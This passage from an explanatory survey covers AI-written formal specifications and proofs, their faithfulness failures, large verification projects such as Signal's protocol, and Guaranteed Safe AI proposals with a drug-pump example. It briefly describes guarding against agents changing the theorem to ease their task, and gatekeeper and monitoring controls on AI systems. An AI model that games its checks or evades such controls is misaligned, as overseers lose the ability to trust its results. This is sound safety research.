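- When a message arrives from a later election round, the real code updates its own round number and then processes the message. The model refused such messages, which left out something that happens in every election.

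A model that allows behaviors the code doesn't have can raise false alarms, and one that leaves out behaviors the code does have can miss bugs. The first mistake can cause both problems, because the model also can't discard an old vote, which the code can do.

These scores are for language models without much help. The same developers built Specula, an agent that compares its formal model with the code and revises it, and they report that it gets full marks for conformance and invariants. In *Specula* (2026), it found 62 bugs, compared with 3 for an agent that had only the official TLA+ tools and 2 for an agent without them. Those two agents also reported violations that can't occur in the real code, because their formal models omitted the relevant details.

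A perfect conformance score is weaker than refinement because the test covers only recorded runs. In one case, the recorded runs never used a certain locking function, so the benchmark had no data to compare for that function.

### Specifications that don't say what people meant

Even a perfect refinement proof is of little use if the specification is wrong. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate this with a program that searches a sorted list for a number. It should return the first position where the number appears, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is missing. For the number 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the answer is 1. Four specifications are wrong in different ways:

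| Mistake in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| It covers only lists without repeated numbers | The proof doesn't apply to the list above |
| It also covers unsorted lists | A correct program may fail verification |
| It doesn't allow the answer −1 | A correct program fails verification |
| It accepts any position that contains the number | A program that returns 3 can pass |

The second and third mistakes are likely to be noticed, because they make a good program fail verification. The first and fourth are more dangerous, because verification can succeed without covering what the user wanted.

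Agarwal and colleagues had AI agents write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. They tested each specification on the official contest data and on inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% of the specifications right, and the other leading models got between 51.1% and 57.8%. The agents often failed to write correct specifications for problems they could solve with a correct program. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests found.

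A successful verification is some, but not very strong, evidence that the specification is right. In *VerusEval* (2026), the verifier accepted many AI-written specifications, but fewer than half of the accepted ones could be proved equivalent to a reference version. The share of correct ones may be higher, because the search for a proof can fail even when two specifications are equivalent.

One easy remedy is to add examples that should fail. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) compared specifications by Claude Opus 4.5 with human ones for 110 programs in Dafny, another language with a built-in verifier. For four programs, Claude's final specification allowed too many inputs or restricted the output too much. The researchers then added statements that the verifier should reject and reported an error to Claude whenever the verifier accepted one.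 Claude corrected all four specifications.

### A false step that Lean accepts

Translating mathematics into Lean carries the same risk. For *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to math problems and altered each one to make it false. AI systems then translated both versions into Lean. If a prover can prove the Lean version of a false step, the translation must have changed the meaning, because a faithful translation would also be false.

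One altered step was "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina, a small model trained to write Lean statements, translated the false step but declared x to be a natural number. That makes the premise impossible, because 3ˣ can then be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, but never 5. An impossible premise implies anything, so Lean accepts a proof of the false step. When Kimina translated the correct version, it correctly made x a real number.

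All four specialized translators in the study often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel, the best of them on correct steps, did this most on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of training models to produce provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less. The method finds only some kinds of mistranslation, so the true error rates may be higher.

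The problem also appears with real students' proofs. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts judged that the system had mistranslated 22 of 117 incorrect proof steps, but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In some cases a student had multiplied matrices whose dimensions didn't match. Lean can't compile such a statement, so the software kept revising it until it compiled, which corrected the student's mistake.

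### Are newer models more faithful?

*Planetarium* (2024) tested how well language models translate descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL, a language for planning problems. About 94.4% of GPT-4o's translations looked valid, but only 24.8% were correct. Dantas and colleagues give a range of 24.8% to 34.2% for correct translations, and use it to argue that specification is the main bottleneck for safe agents. These figures come from language models that are now well out of date.

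In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested translations of 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted the translations as faithful for only 57.7% of them. People reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but were not accepted, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

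In one of these, the original statement was that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Some matrices have no inverse, but Lean's main library assigns them the inverse 0 for convenience. The set containing only the zero matrix then meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false.

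The compiler's error messages helped GPT-5.2 produce more translations that the judges accepted, but also led to more that compiled and were rejected. Without any tools, it produced 54 translations that compiled, of which the judges accepted 45 and rejected 9. With access to the compiler, it produced 203, of which the judges accepted 127 and rejected 76.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did much better without tools. More than 94% of their translations compiled, and a GPT-5.2 judge accepted 83.3% of the statements for each model. A further review by two AI systems found that only 4 of the 54 rejected translations were wrong. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes.

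This result is likely when the translator improves and the judge does not. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the translations are bad, but only 8% are correct when 1% are bad. The review isn't conclusive, because it covered only the rejected translations and Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. The models may also have seen the textbooks during training.

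Textbook statements are also unusually precise. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, whose job engineers can specify fairly exactly, and a user interface to the car's seat, because no formula defines comfort. A better tool for translating requirements into formal language can't help much if people haven't decided what they want.

### Proofs by the million lines

Writing specifications is still difficult, but proofs now take far less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

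OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from a Russian technology news site, explains that the project turned existing fuzz tests into specifications. Fuzz tests run a program on many random inputs to see whether it crashes. Each theorem covers every input up to 64 megabytes, more than 10 to the power of 150 million inputs in all. The proofs come to about 180 million lines in Rocq, the proof language formerly called Coq. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one that could make the widely used library libexpat write past the end of a block of memory.

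The proof shows that a single-threaded test program built from the library, compiled for RISC-V chips, never crashes with a memory error on any input within the size limit. It doesn't show that the library gives correct answers, so a calendar library that returned wrong dates could pass. The proof also covers only the functions that the test program uses, and the same library compiled for another type of chip would need its own proof.

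Google DeepMind's project went further for a single piece of software. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced that AI agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. In the accompanying paper, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, list four properties:

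- Handshake secrecy: an attacker can't learn the keys that two people agree on when they start a conversation.
- Authentication: an attacker can't impersonate either of them.
- Forward secrecy: stealing today's keys doesn't reveal earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after a theft of keys, the conversation can become secure again through new keys.

A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then worked on the proofs without help. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification, so the agents couldn't make their task easier by changing the theorem.

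The proof is about 6.5 million lines long, but people have to trust only about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a description of how the chip works. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, reading those lines would take nine days, while reading the proof would take about six years. Nine days of reading is feasible, though judging whether a specification is right is harder than reading it.

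EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover only a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library.

| | seL4 | The 123 libraries | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the proofs | people | Claude | AI agents |
| Verified code | C, later machine code | RISC-V machine code | ARM machine code |
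| Property | matches its full specification | no memory crash in a test program | four security properties of one-to-one messaging |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | about 180 million | about 6.5 million |

Verifying machine code directly means people don't have to trust the compiler or define the meaning of each programming language. They still have to trust the description of the chip and, for ordinary programs, the description of the operating system. Keles therefore wants developers to stop calling software "formally verified" and to state which properties they have verified. As the libraries and Signal show, the same phrase could describe a program that never crashes or one that keeps messages secret.

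### Extending proofs to the world

None of the Signal proofs protects a user whose unlocked phone is stolen, because the phone's owner and the thief are not part of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose including more of the outside world. Their framework has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
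- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may also establish a limit on the probability of harm.

Imagine an AI that controls a drug pump. Each hour it can add up to d milligrams to a patient's blood, and the specification is that the blood must never contain more than 50 milligrams. The world model assumes that the body removes at least 10% of the drug every hour. If the blood contains x milligrams now, with x ≤ 50, it contains at most

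0.9x + d ≤ 45 + d

an hour later. With d = 5, the amount never exceeds 50, whatever the AI does. This is the same kind of invariant proof as for the refund agent, with the body added to the model.

A patient with failing kidneys might remove only 5% of the drug an hour. If the AI gives this patient 5 milligrams every hour, the amount in the body passes 50 milligrams after 14 hours and approaches 100. The proof is valid, but its world model is wrong for this patient.

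The designer can make the model more cautious by assuming only that the body removes at least 5% of the drug an hour. The maximum dose is then 2.5 milligrams an hour, which may be too little for most patients. If the model also allowed for a patient who removes none of the drug, the pump would have to stop for good after 50 milligrams. Each possibility added to the world model can make the proof safer to rely on but the system less useful, as it did for guards that cannot see everything relevant.

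Andrew Dickson criticizes such proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs apply to symbols, so guarantees about the physical world can be only as good as the model and measurements behind them. The dangers that worry people most, such as engineered diseases or large-scale manipulation, involve bodies and societies that nobody can model accurately enough. Proofs about physical machines are also harder to check than proofs about software. Anyone with a copy of a program can rerun a Lean proof about it, but someone has to inspect a pump to check that it matches its blueprint.

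Supporters accept that the guarantee depends on the world model, but dispute how much this matters. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the model needs only as much detail as the specification and the intended use require. The pump's designer, for example, has to model only the slowest rate at which the body removes the drug. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro also argued for designing new hardware and software so that their properties can be proved, which is easier than proving properties of existing systems. This is a good answer for pumps and power grids, where engineers choose the design and can measure the important quantities. It is much weaker for an AI that gives people advice, because the harm depends on what they do with the advice.

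ARIA, a British government research agency, launched a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. The program aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses world models and proofs to check what other AI systems may do, for example in managing an electricity grid. The original plan was also to monitor the system in operation and switch to a simpler, safer controller if events contradicted the world model.

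Such monitoring could work well for the pump. If the patient starts with none of the drug and the pump adds 5 milligrams an hour, the world model allows at most 9.5 milligrams after two hours. The patient with failing kidneys would have 9.75, so a precise enough sensor could reveal the problem about 12 hours before the amount reached the limit. With an engineered disease, an outbreak might be the first sign that the world model was wrong.
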